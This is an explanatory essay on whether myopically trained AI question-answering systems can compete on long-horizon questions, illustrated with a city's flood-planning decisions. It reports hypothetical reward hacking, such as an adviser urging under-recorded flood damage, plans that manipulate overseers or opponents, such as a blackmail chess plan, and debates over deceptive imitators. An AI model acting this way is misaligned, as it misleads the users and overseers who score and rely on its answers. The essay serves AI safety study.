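# Whether a myopic question-answering system can stay competitive on long-horizon questions

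## What is being compared, and what "myopic" means here

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system whose only intended output is answers to questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents this design as a way to restrain a possibly dangerous AI by limiting it to answering questions. The restraint is only partial because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, the answers still inform the decisions of users, who act in the world. If training rewarded an oracle for some later outcome, it could use its answers to bring that outcome about.

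One proposed remedy is a myopic objective, which counts only the score of the present answer and gives no weight to later scores or events. But many of the questions people most want answered are long-horizon questions, such as which plan, strategy or research direction to choose, and the right answer depends on consequences months or years away. It is not clear that a myopic system can advise on these questions as well as a system that developers have optimized for long-run results.

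Most training of AI agents runs the other way. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model numerical rewards for what it does and adjust it to earn more of them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, set the ordinary objective beside the myopic one. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the last step),

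where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. The myopic version keeps rᵢ and drops the rest, which is the same as setting γ to 0. If each step is a year and γ is 0.95, a reward nine years off still counts for about 63 percent of its face value. With γ at 0 it counts for nothing. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, drew the consequence in an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research: the later reward gives the present action no incentive. An action that pays off only by setting up a high reward later, such as tampering with the reward itself, is an investment, and a myopic objective offers no return on it.

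Armstrong and O'Rourke want this property for a related reason. An oracle that gained from the state of the world after many questions might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

### A city asks about floods

Suppose a city asks how to cut its flood losses over the next twenty years. It could raise the river wall, buy out the houses in the lowest district, restore a wetland upstream, or do some of each in some order. Two advisers write plans. Reviewers score the myopic adviser's plan once, in the first week, on how much they expect it to save. Developers train the non-myopic adviser on what happens to the city, in a simulation or in the real world.

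| Event | Score of the myopic adviser's first answer | Score of the non-myopic adviser's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: reviewers estimate what the plan would save | This is the whole score | May supply an early reward |
| Year 3: the city returns with a question about pumps | No effect; the new answer gets its own score | The reward for the new answer counts toward the old one |
| Year 9: the river floods | No effect | Losses avoided raise the score |
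| Year 20: the city totals its recorded losses | No effect | Settles the score |

The non-myopic adviser gains from anything that lowers the recorded total, including advising the city to record damage less thoroughly. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. The myopic adviser gains nothing from a falsified register in year 20, but it gains from a plan that looks better to the reviewers than it is. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their own method has this problem, since it leaves the agent an incentive to manipulate whoever supplies the score.

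Both advisers need foresight, the ability to predict what would follow from an action or plan. To compare a wall with a wetland, they must estimate how often the river will top the wall in 2040. Steering, by contrast, means choosing outputs because of the later states of the world they bring about. If the city asks what would save the most, an adviser that recommends the wall because it predicts the wall will save the most is using foresight to answer. It is steering if it recommends the wall because wall-building will keep the city coming back for advice, though the document it hands over could be identical in both cases.

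Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* on this distinction. Their Predictor may forecast what agents will do, and even what its own published answers will cause. These forecasts remain statements about the world so long as training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of those answers. They call such training consequence-invariant, meaning that it fits the model to a fixed body of data and the consequences of deploying the model's predictions never feed back into it.

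"Horizon" can also refer either to how far ahead a question looks or to how much work it takes to answer. Whether the city's main bridge will still be standing in 2046 is a question about the distant future that may take very little work, while rewriting a large program in another language can take thousands of steps and be finished by Friday. A myopic objective restricts how far off the consequences that count can be, but it doesn't limit how long the system may think. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as something bounded by a reward or by a response from the environment that the model could react to. On that definition, an oracle might spend a week of computing on the flood plan, trying and discarding drafts, and still have taken one step if it received no reward or outside response in the meantime. That step would be very large, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that long or high-impact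 single steps are very hard to evaluate.

### Three places where the horizon can be cut

People who call a system myopic may be referring to its score, its training procedure or its reasoning. A system can be myopic in one of these senses and not in another, and much of the disagreement about myopia comes from confusing them.

The score is short-sighted if it doesn't depend on anything that happens after the answer. An overseer (a person, a model or both) can give such a score and still think about the future by using approval, which is a score given now for how good the overseer expects the consequences to be. Outcome feedback is not short-sighted, because it depends on what happened after someone acted on the answer. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples falls between the two. Their oracle names the company whose stock will do best over the coming week, people act on the answer, and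 the oracle is rewarded when the week is over. The objective covers a single output, since no later answer affects the reward. But the reward does depend on a week of real events, which the answer may have influenced, since a published prediction that a stock will rise can prompt investors to bid it up.

The training procedure is myopic if it gives an answer no credit for reward that arrives later. *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that explains the MONA paper, distinguishes two ways a trained system comes to take the future into account. In "foresight-via-reward", whoever sets the reward judges how useful an action will be later and includes that in the immediate reward. In "foresight-via-optimization", the training algorithm credits each action with the value of everything it makes possible, and so discovers strategies that no overseer had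 to think of. The MONA method prevents the second kind of foresight and keeps the first.

Demski's *IID vs Myopia* gives a more general scheme, which assigns a weight to every pair of a decision and a reward for how much that decision should value that reward. "Absolute" myopia puts all of a decision's weight on its own reward. "Episodic" myopia spreads the weight over one episode and stops at its end. The scheme is useful because anyone who uses it to claim that a system is myopic has to name the unit, such as a single decision or an episode. An agent that runs the city's flood defenses for twenty simulated years, and whose decisions can value rewards from anywhere in the simulation, is myopic in the episodic sense, but that kind of myopia doesn't help here.

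The model's reasoning is short-sighted if the model does not look far ahead when it works out an answer. Neither the score nor the training forces the reasoning to be short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of language models, which learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time but produce coherent paragraphs.

The systems discussed from here on have short-sighted scoring and training, but they may reason as far ahead as they can. A flood adviser that could not think past next spring would be safe, but it could not answer questions about later floods.

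Some authors define myopia more strictly. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who did much to bring the term into the field, argues in the discussion beneath Demski's post that a safe myopic system needs an objective over its own output alone, one that disregards the output's consequences. A reply objects that any goal about the world can be turned into a goal about outputs by scoring each output by its expected value under the original goal. Hubinger's amended version asks for a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output". The flood adviser is hard to classify under that standard because its score depends only on the document and is final in week one, yet the reviewers arrive at the score by thinking through twenty years of consequences. The adviser has a myopic objective by the definition used here but probably not by Hubinger's, and whether the difference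 matters for safety is disputed.

### Why short-sighted training may not yield a short-sighted model

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes an incentive but guarantees nothing about the resulting model. A model might learn long-range aims elsewhere, for instance from human text, and act on them even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

*Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, describes a thought experiment in which a myopic objective leads to far-sighted behavior. An agent can press a button that gives +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. If it counts only the present episode, it should press. But suppose it assumes that its predecessor reasoned the same way. Pressing is then evidence that the predecessor also pressed, which would bring the present episode's total to −9, while refraining is evidence that the predecessor refrained, for a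 total of 0. So the agent refrains, as though it cared about its successors. This requires a fairly sophisticated agent with an unusual decision theory, and the argument is about what could happen, not about an observed result in a trained system.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, trained systems, though very simple ones. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it next round. With the discount factor at zero, the agent should always defect. Plain learning algorithms mostly did. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Under this training, some learners cooperated with their future selves. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that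 estimates the value of each action, also cooperated some of the time.

The procedure that produced a far-sighted model in the population result was not myopic as a whole. Its outer loop compared learners after many steps, so it selected for delayed benefits that the inner loop could not detect. The same thing could happen with a commercial product. A developer might score every flood plan in week one and then, a year later, keep whichever version of the model had the most satisfied cities. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by definition, since consequence-invariant training also forbids letting deployment outcomes influence the choice of future Predictors. Assessing a claim of myopia therefore requires knowing how the developer chose between versions, as well as how it trained each one.

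### Terms of a fair comparison

The capability tax is the loss in answer quality, or the extra cost for equal quality, from using a myopic system instead of the best non-myopic alternative. Suppose a non-myopic rival's flood plan would save the city $100 million and the myopic oracle's would save $95 million. The tax is 5 percent. If the oracle's plan also saves $100 million but takes three times as many hours to review, the tax is the cost of the extra hours. A myopic system is competitive when the tax is small enough that users would not switch. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, worried about the pressure to switch in the comments on Hubinger (2019), *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*. He asked how his AI could compete if it optimized only for a human's understanding of what serves long-term goals while other AIs optimized with a superhuman understanding. In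 that discussion, Hubinger argued that myopia greatly reduces capability under some training schemes and increases it under others, so a figure for the tax means little unless the training scheme is specified. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is more pessimistic, saying that myopic goals often reduce performance and that techniques like MONA only partly offset the loss.

A fair test gives both systems the same base model, computing budget, tools and human time. In the language-model experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, both sides used the same family of model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and received exactly the same supervision. They differed only in whether training carried rewards from the end of the episode back to the beginning. Human time is the easiest item to overlook. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or from whole research projects. If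 a thousand hours of expert review went into the oracle's flood plan, the rival should get a thousand hours too, perhaps spent on a better record of flood damage. The measure of performance also has to be one that neither side trained on. A myopically trained agent will collect less total reward than an ordinary one almost by definition, and if the reward is faulty, the agent with the lower total may have done better work.

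The myopic system has to compete with two alternatives. The first is the same model trained on outcomes. *AI Safety* (2026) describes rewards for downstream effects as the practice with current frontier models, so this alternative is close to the default. But no developer can wait twenty years for a city's flood record before updating a model, so in practice the training will use simulated outcomes, historical outcomes or early signs. The second alternative is an agent that carries out the plan itself and changes it when, for example, the third winter is wetter than forecast. If long plans cannot be written out in advance, as some critics hold, this agent has an advantage that no single document can match. A fair comparison would be between this agent and an oracle that the city can consult again every year, with each answer scored separately.

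Bengio and colleagues, among others, think a myopic oracle can compete. They hold that a system can predict what a plan will lead to without caring about the outcome, so one with no stake in the city's future can in principle advise on it as well as its data and computing power allow. Their opponents hold that skill at bringing about distant results comes together with the pursuit of those results. On this view, an adviser kept from pursuing them will write a worse plan, and one that writes an equally good plan has probably stopped being myopic in any way that matters.

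## Which long-horizon questions a single answer can settle

A city's questions about its river differ in how much work they require from the adviser. Some need only foresight, for which a model of consequences is enough. Others also need a search, in which the adviser generates possible actions and compares them. For some projects, no answer given in advance can be complete, because the right later steps depend on information that isn't available yet.

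| Kind of question | The city's version | What the adviser must work out | Is a model of consequences enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting an event | Will the river top the wall before 2046? | The probability of the event | Yes |
| Judging a given plan | What would a higher wall save? | Losses with the plan and without it | Yes |
| Producing a plan | What should we build, and in what order? | The best of a very large set of plans | No, it also takes a search over plans |
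| Choosing a research direction | Should we study the rain or the tides first? | What each study might find, and what the city would then do | No, it takes a search within each possible finding |
| Guiding a project as it unfolds | What should we do this year, given last year? | The best next action, again and again | No, it takes a new search after each piece of news |

### Forecasts and verdicts on a given plan

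If the river has a 1 percent chance of topping the wall in any year, and the years are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in twenty years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. Estimating the 1 percent is harder, because it depends on rainfall, land use upstream, the condition of the wall and what people do. To predict the flood risk in 2040, an adviser has to predict whether the council will have raised the wall by then. It may therefore have to model people who are searching for good plans, although it chooses only what number to report.

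Judging a plan requires two forecasts, one with the plan and one without it. If a flood would cost $400 million and a higher wall would cut the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.25 percent, the wall would reduce expected losses over twenty years from $80 million to $20 million, saving $60 million before the cost of the wall.

Some people who discuss oracles mean only systems that predict how a plan supplied by a person would go. Such a system could still help produce plans if someone gave it candidates one at a time and kept the best. The search would happen outside the oracle, and the result could be no better than the best candidate.

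### Producing a plan

If the city has four options each year (work on the wall, buy out houses, restore wetland, or do nothing), there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible schedules over twenty years. An adviser that judged one per second would need about 35,000 years to judge them all. A competent planner rules out whole groups of schedules at once and concentrates on the rest, and an adviser can do this within a single answer.

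Such a search might also find dangerous plans. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post that paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that the danger comes from which plan is chosen, no matter who carries it out. Wentworth's character imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He expects most of the plans near the top to involve gathering resources and power, and most ways of doing that to be hostile to human values. If he is right, an oracle that only writes plans would still produce dangerous ones. Asking for a hundred plans and throwing out the bad ones would not help much if good plans are far rarer than one in a hundred.

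A commenter on the post objected that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, where it plainly fails. The commenter listed other tasks, from writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy, and asked why the danger should begin at curing cancer. One answer was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Another was that chess programs are safe because programmers can describe the whole space of moves and confine the search to it.

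The city can also limit the search by asking for the best schedule of the four listed measures. The adviser then can't propose falsifying the damage register, but it also can't propose a useful measure that nobody listed, such as paying upstream farmers to hold floodwater in their fields. A rival with an open-ended search might find that measure.

If the city asks for whatever is most likely to work, the answer could surprise it in good or bad ways. In a commenter's chess example, the oracle's plan is for the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that the grandmaster realizes the player knows about his affair and tries to lose. Myopic scoring doesn't exclude such a plan, because if the overseer scores only the chance of winning, the plan scores well on the day the oracle writes it.

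### Choosing a research direction

Suppose the city doesn't know whether its floods come mainly from rain upstream or from the tides, and thinks the two equally likely. A wetland would save $100 million if rain is the cause and nothing if it's the tides. A wall would save $60 million either way. Without further study the wall is the better choice, because the wetland's expected saving is only $50 million. A study that settled the cause would let the city build the wetland if it's rain and the wall if it's the tides, for an average saving of $80 million. The study is therefore worth up to $20 million. To get that figure, the adviser had to work out the best action for each possible result.

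A single answer can include instructions for each possible finding of a study if the adviser can list the findings beforehand. But the study might show that the ground under the city is sinking, and the adviser can't write instructions for a cause no one has considered. Even when a single answer can't settle the whole research program, it can settle which study to do first, because that takes only a rough estimate of how useful each one is likely to be. Chess programs make similar estimates when they can't follow a line of play to the end. They estimate how good the position is and compare it with the alternatives.

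### Plans too large to write in advance

In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that hard projects in general face this difficulty, because the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. His example was biological experimentation. A written plan that replaced the experimenter would have to be a decision tree, with an instruction for each possible result, for each result that might follow that, and so on.

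The tree grows fast. Suppose the city will run six trials of flood measures, each with ten possible results, and wants every choice to take account of all the results so far. There are 10⁶ possible sequences of results, so a complete plan needs a million recommendations about what to build, plus 111,111 instructions about which trial to run next. If the city instead comes back after each result, the adviser answers only seven questions, six about which trial to run and one about what to build.

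A good planner can reduce some of this work. If the order of the results makes no difference, the million sequences reduce to 5,005 tallies. Sometimes a single rule is enough, such as raising the wall by half a meter once the river has come close to the top twice in ten years. Soares had said that no oracle could set out its chess moves at the start of a game, and commenters debated how much written rules could help a player. Some thought a superhuman author might find new principles that would greatly improve a beginner's play. Others thought the beginner would still apply them too slowly and make too many mistakes to beat a strong player. Rules should work better for flood defense than for chess against a grandmaster, who looks for gaps in them.

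Soares also argues that the right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the problem in new terms. Someone planning for every surprise in advance has to do that rethinking for all the results that might occur, while an experimenter does it mostly for the ones that do. A system that can reason on the spot works as a compressed plan, because the instruction "run the trial and think about what you find" replaces the whole tree of planned responses.

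He concluded that an oracle asked for a plan of this difficulty has four possible outputs:

- It reports that it found no plan.
- It runs out of memory and time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold.
- It asks for live observations and returns one local action at a time, which people will by default be unable to interpret.

Neither kind of failed answer would help the city. A plan that runs a reasoner might require the city to put a new AI system in charge of the river. The city's safety would then depend on that system, even if the oracle itself were harmless. An oracle that returned one action at a time might give staff instructions each morning on how far to open each sluice, without a reason they could check.

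For ordinary projects, the reasoner in the plan can be human. For example, a plan can have the city's engineers review the wall every five years, and it works as long as they can understand what has happened since the last review. Soares had harder tasks in mind. He allowed that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, and he was most confident in applying the argument to what he calls pivotal acts, which are actions large enough to change humanity's prospects with advanced AI.

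### Asking again after each result

In a later discussion of the argument, alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt replied that the user can ask for the best next action each time. Christiano saw no important difference between asking once and asking many times as new things happen. Greenblatt described an AI that works toward an objective six months away while a person rates each hour of its work on how well it seems to serve that objective. At forty hours a week, that comes to about a thousand ratings. He accepted that this might reduce performance somewhat, though he thought it unclear how much, and pointed out that training on long-run results is very expensive.

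An adviser that answers repeatedly only has to write out the branch that events follow, but it still has to consider the others. To recommend this year's trial, it has to estimate what the city could do with each possible result, including how good its own later advice will be. So the method saves a great deal of writing and reading, but not as much thinking. It also suits only decisions that can wait for someone to consult the adviser, such as next year's budget. Deciding whether to open a sluice gate in a rising river may be too urgent.

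One of the four cases in Soares's original comment was already a system that takes in live observations and returns actions. He held that calling it an oracle is false comfort, because people would then have to align that system. Christiano and Greenblatt dispute whether it would need any long-run goals, but the disagreement is mainly about safety. Soares's argument rules out a complete written plan for certain tasks. It gives no reason to think that a system consulted step by step would fail at them, and it doesn't show that a myopic objective would make the system good enough at each step.

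Another participant accepted Soares's point for planning, where surprises keep disrupting the work, but doubted that it applies to design. An AI might design a rocket in one pass, much as a language model answers a question, whereas human engineers would build prototypes, discover what their specification had left out, and revise it. According to the participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, finds this implausible because he thinks engineering requires trying an idea, seeing how it fails and trying again, which is the same skill as recovering from surprises in a long plan. The participant replied that this argument looks less convincing as language models get better at reasoning, because a large enough network may do in one pass what people have to work out in stages.

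The city could test the distinction by asking the adviser to design a floodgate that must hold back four meters of water and close within twenty minutes. Even if Yudkowsky is right that designing it takes many failed attempts, those failures can happen in a simulator while the adviser prepares one answer. The adviser needs to consult the city again only where the simulator is wrong, for instance about how silt builds up around the hinges. Running the gate for twenty years is different, because no simulator in year one can predict the weather in year twelve.

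### What multi-step competence requires a system to know

When the city consults an adviser after every development, the adviser takes in the history so far and the city's goal, and returns the next action. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define an agent this way in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any such agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

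Their environment has a finite set of states, such as "river high, gate open", and a fixed probability for where each action leads from each state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice among several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent can fail sometimes, but on every goal up to depth n its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, an onlooker can then estimate any of the environment's probabilities, P, with an error of at most

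√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof amounts to offering the agent bets and inferring probabilities from its choices. Suppose the low district floods 3 times in 10 when staff close the gate at high water, and the onlooker doesn't know this. The agent can meet its goal either by pressing a red button and then seeing the district flood at most k times over ten closings at high water, or by pressing a blue button and then seeing it flood more than k times. With k at 2, the red option has a 38 percent chance of success, so the best agent presses blue. With k at 3, the chance is 65 percent, so it presses red. From this switch at 3 out of 10, the onlooker can estimate the probability of flooding. For an agent with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 15 percentage points at depth 21, which corresponds to ten closings, and about 5 points at depth 201.

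Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience and queried them with goals of various depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals. But these agents had explicit models built in, so the experiment shows that an onlooker can recover a model from behavior, not that an agent without a built-in model would form one.

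By contrast, the paper proves that an agent serving only immediate goals, which the very next state must satisfy, can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If the wall and the wetland are equally likely to keep the district dry tomorrow, either choice is optimal, whether that likelihood is 1 percent or 99 percent. Richens and colleagues call these agents myopic, but the flood oracle differs from them because its score can depend on how well it describes the next twenty years. An oracle needs a model to give accurate probabilities for many events, but if reviewers score it only on picking the plan they like best, it might learn their preferences and very little about the river.

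The main theorem removes most of the advantage a non-myopic rival might seem to have. Training on outcomes can't produce a generally competent long-range planner that lacks knowledge of consequences, so both advisers have to acquire that knowledge. The proof applies whatever the training method, so it gives no reason to think that only outcome training can produce a model of consequences. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the model exists in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan.

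The guarantee is weak for rare events, which matter greatly in a flood plan. With P at 1 percent, δ at 0.1 and depth 201, the permitted error is about 1 percentage point, so an agent could meet the standard and still treat the hundred-year flood as impossible. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that it sees the whole state. But a warming climate changes the odds of a flood, a demolished neighborhood may never return, and no gauge shows how much water the soil upstream is holding.

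Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes some of these conditions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is there because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would do at least half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing.

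Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomize. With the same gate, the best agent would rather bet on three dry closings in a row (34 percent) than on one flood (30 percent), but would choose one flood over four dry closings (24 percent). Those two choices place the probability of a flood between about 28 and 32 percent.

The extension to hidden states is of limited use to a city. It implies that an optimal agent knows the underlying probabilities even if every state looks the same to it, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states and there is no deadline, so after the first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the underlying world, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for delay could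 make the result false. Both caveats apply to a city, which judges its flood defenses largely by gauge readings and damage surveys and wants the defenses finished before the next big flood.

Richens and colleagues conclude that when no one can learn the environment well enough beforehand, success on long tasks is not guaranteed, and an agent will have to learn as it goes, at the speed the environment allows. The city can learn from only one flood season a year, whichever adviser it uses. A myopic adviser can also learn from each season if the city includes the new records in its next question.

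## Getting foresight by imitating or predicting far-sighted reasoners

A developer can get far-sighted answers from a myopic objective by scoring the adviser on how closely its answer matches what a far-sighted reasoner would say. Suppose the city could ask its best engineers to study the river for five years. The developer could then train the adviser to write the report those engineers would write. The score would be final as soon as someone compared the two reports. But to score well, the adviser would have to reproduce the engineers' conclusions about 2040, so it would need much of their foresight.

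The city can't convene such a panel for every question, so the proposal needs a reasoner that someone can define precisely without assembling it.

### A tree of consultants

The best-known candidate is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a person named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this the best way he knows to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems.

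If Hugh simply passes each question along, the tree never does any work. A commenter on the post described a strategy that does finish. Hugh answers any question he can manage alone. He splits a harder question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy, and combines the answers. A copy that gets stuck can report that it made no progress. For the flood plan, the tree might look like this:

| Level | Example of a question | Consultations |
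|---|---|---|
| First | What should the city build over the next twenty years? | 1 |
| One below | What would a wetland upstream save? | 10 |
| Two below | How much water would the wetland hold in a wet winter? | 100 |
| Three below | How fast does water soak into the soil there in January? | 1,000 |
| Four below | What do the soil samples from the north field show? | 10,000 |

With ten sub-questions per person and four levels below the first, one HCH answer takes 11,111 consultations. At an hour each, that is more than five years of full-time work for one person. Separate branches may solve the same sub-problem many times, which would waste some of that work. Producing a thousand answers to train a model on would take over 11 million hours. The point of imitating HCH is to get its answer from a single model with a tiny fraction of the work.

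Developers can approach this target in rounds, without running the whole tree, through a procedure called iterated distillation and amplification. They first train a model to imitate Hugh answering alone. Hugh then answers harder questions with the help of ten calls to that model, and the developers train a second model on his answers. In the next round, he consults the second model. After four rounds of assisted answers, the latest model approximates a tree with four levels below the first, though each training example required only one answer from Hugh and ten calls to a model. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes compared the procedure's implicit tree of questions to HCH.

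Christiano warns that a system built this way differs from a direct prediction of HCH. It is easier to build, but he expects it to predict less well because it consults its own predictions at each level. It can't be more capable than its underlying predictor, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable. That shortfall would be a capability tax, since the city would be paying for a powerful model and using only as much of its ability as shows up in its predictions of Hugh's answers. He was more hopeful about an approval-based variant, which trains the model to maximize Hugh's evaluation of its answers.

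The ideal tree's capability is also uncertain. A commenter asked Christiano to consider a tree with ten levels, in which each person makes ten queries and thinks for one day. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if consultants could pass around pointers to material, though he noted that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. A flood plan may suit the tree better, because someone can estimate the runoff from one field without understanding the whole river.

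### The dispute over copying far-sighted reasoning

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (2021) proposed building agents that care only about their next action. He thought such an agent could still do far-sighted work, such as running a company, by simulating a process like HCH. He also thought it would never have a reason to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Hubinger had skipped the hard part. He gave the example of designing a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine whose effects would extend over hours and days. He argued that this is far-sighted work even if no individual component of the system doing it models the future, just as no transistor in a computer does. A participant called TekhneMakre restated this as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans bring about specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, the AI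 must have reasoned about such consequences.

Yudkowsky and Hubinger both agreed with the law. Hubinger's agent would reason about the distant future as much as the task required, but only to produce the answer that HCH would give. Both therefore accepted that a competitive imitator needs foresight, but they disagreed about whether foresight of that quality can exist without steering.

A participant called dxu then raised an objection, arguing from a model of Yudkowsky's views without necessarily sharing them. A model trained to imitate a far-sighted process would either copy it too crudely to capture what makes it useful, or copy it faithfully enough to reproduce its dangers. A model that imitates a consulting firm, for example, might learn too little of the firm's hydrology to be useful, or it might learn the hydrology along with the firm's habit of padding plans to win the next contract.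 dxu argued that deception is one of the strategies that good planning produces, so no simple filter could remove it and leave the rest intact.

Hubinger granted that a faithful copy of a deceptive process would deceive, but said the solution is to imitate a process that wouldn't. Developers would imitate such a process rather than run it because the ones that might be both safe and competitive, like HCH, are too inefficient to run. This reply answers part of the dilemma, because copying an honest reasoner exactly adds no dishonesty, however far ahead the reasoner looks. It doesn't settle whether any reasoner is both honest and powerful enough. dxu raised that question next, and Hubinger had said only that he tended to think HCH isn't dangerous.

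He also conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough for tasks like Yudkowsky's. John Wentworth had suggested that Yudkowsky would find HCH either dangerous or, more realistically, too weak. The concession matters less for the city, whose questions are closer to work that teams of engineers already do.

Edouard Harris, another participant, asked whether the real problem was trust. He imagined running a copy of a well-meaning man named Bob at high speed, giving him a million subjective years to think. Yudkowsky answered that the problem was the copying, because imitations of Bob would be imperfect and the imperfections would be lethal once the copies did vast amounts of work. Small errors accumulate in the tree. If each consultant independently had a 99.99 percent chance of giving the answer Hugh would have given, all 11,111 answers would match his only about a third of the time. Many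 of the errors would be harmless, and consultants could check one another, but checking wouldn't catch an error that every copy shares.

Hubinger accepted this as an objection to straightforward imitation. A model that behaves like Bob in training may have some other aim that also produces Bob-like behavior. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely go wrong. Under his plan, developers would inspect the model early, before it is capable of deception, and then keep it within the myopic class throughout training. He guessed that the inspection tools would be the hardest part. The plan depended on methods that did not yet exist, and the argument about imitation shows at most that a safe far-sighted imitator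 is possible.

TekhneMakre doubted that such an imitator would even be natural, arguing that a system that reasons about distant consequences will, by strong default, come to pursue some of them. Hubinger agreed about the default but denied that it was a necessity. He cited as proof LCDT, a decision theory under which an agent assumes that its actions can't influence other agents. Joe Collman thought LCDT removed the bad incentives but was too broken to be useful. A simulation of HCH contains many simulated people, and an LCDT agent would reason badly about them because it would assume that nothing it changed elsewhere in the simulation could affect them. If Collman is right, using LCDT to prevent steering would also make the system less capable.

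### Stronger targets than HCH

Since HCH is probably too weak, Hubinger proposed giving the myopic model a more demanding target. One of his examples is imitative generalization, in which the model outputs the hypothesis h that maximizes

(HCH's prior for h) × (the likelihood of h).

The prior is the probability HCH assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose HCH assigns a prior of 0.6 to the hypothesis that heavy rain alone causes a city's floods, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that floods need both a high tide and saturated soil. If the flood records have a probability of 0.001 under the first hypothesis and 0.02 under the second, multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.0006 and 0.002. The model should output the second hypothesis because its product is larger, despite its lower prior.

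The advantage over plain imitation is that HCH only has to judge hypotheses. The model searches for them and may find one that no consultant in the tree would have thought of. The objective is still myopic because the score depends only on the hypothesis and on records that already exist. But HCH has to give sensible priors to the hypotheses the model finds, which may include long, technical ones that merely sound plausible. Hubinger expected the method to go substantially further than imitating HCH and thought it safe for a myopic optimizer but unsafe for a non-myopic one.

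His other example was AI safety via market making, in which one model predicts what a person will end up believing and another supplies arguments that would change the prediction. He suspected that a myopic model wouldn't deceive anyone in this setup but would exploit the person's approval in unsafe ways.

dxu replied that both proposals push the problem back a step, and asked what would follow if every sufficiently powerful objective turned out to be non-myopic. Imitative generalization is a counterexample only if it is in fact powerful enough, and the thread offers no test of that. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, added a commercial objection. He didn't know how large the penalty for a myopic training objective would be, but he doubted that laboratories would tolerate much of one before they declined to adopt it.

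### Predicting what would be observed

A second approach uses a model that predicts ordinary observations, and the user asks it what would follow if some condition held. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for language models, which it treats as predictors of whatever their data collection would pick up. On this view, prompting a model with a document means asking what would come next in a world where that document had appeared. The predictor is myopic in that it makes each output the best prediction it can, without choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier.

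In one of their examples, the user conditions on a researcher starting a project and asks for an observation of the outcome a year later. To answer, the model has to infer what the researcher did in between. The city could condition such a model on the wall having been built and ask what the city's damage register will show in 2046, which would draw on what the model has learned about rivers. Or it could condition on a respected team having studied the river for five years and ask for the team's report, which would draw on what the model has learned about people who study rivers.

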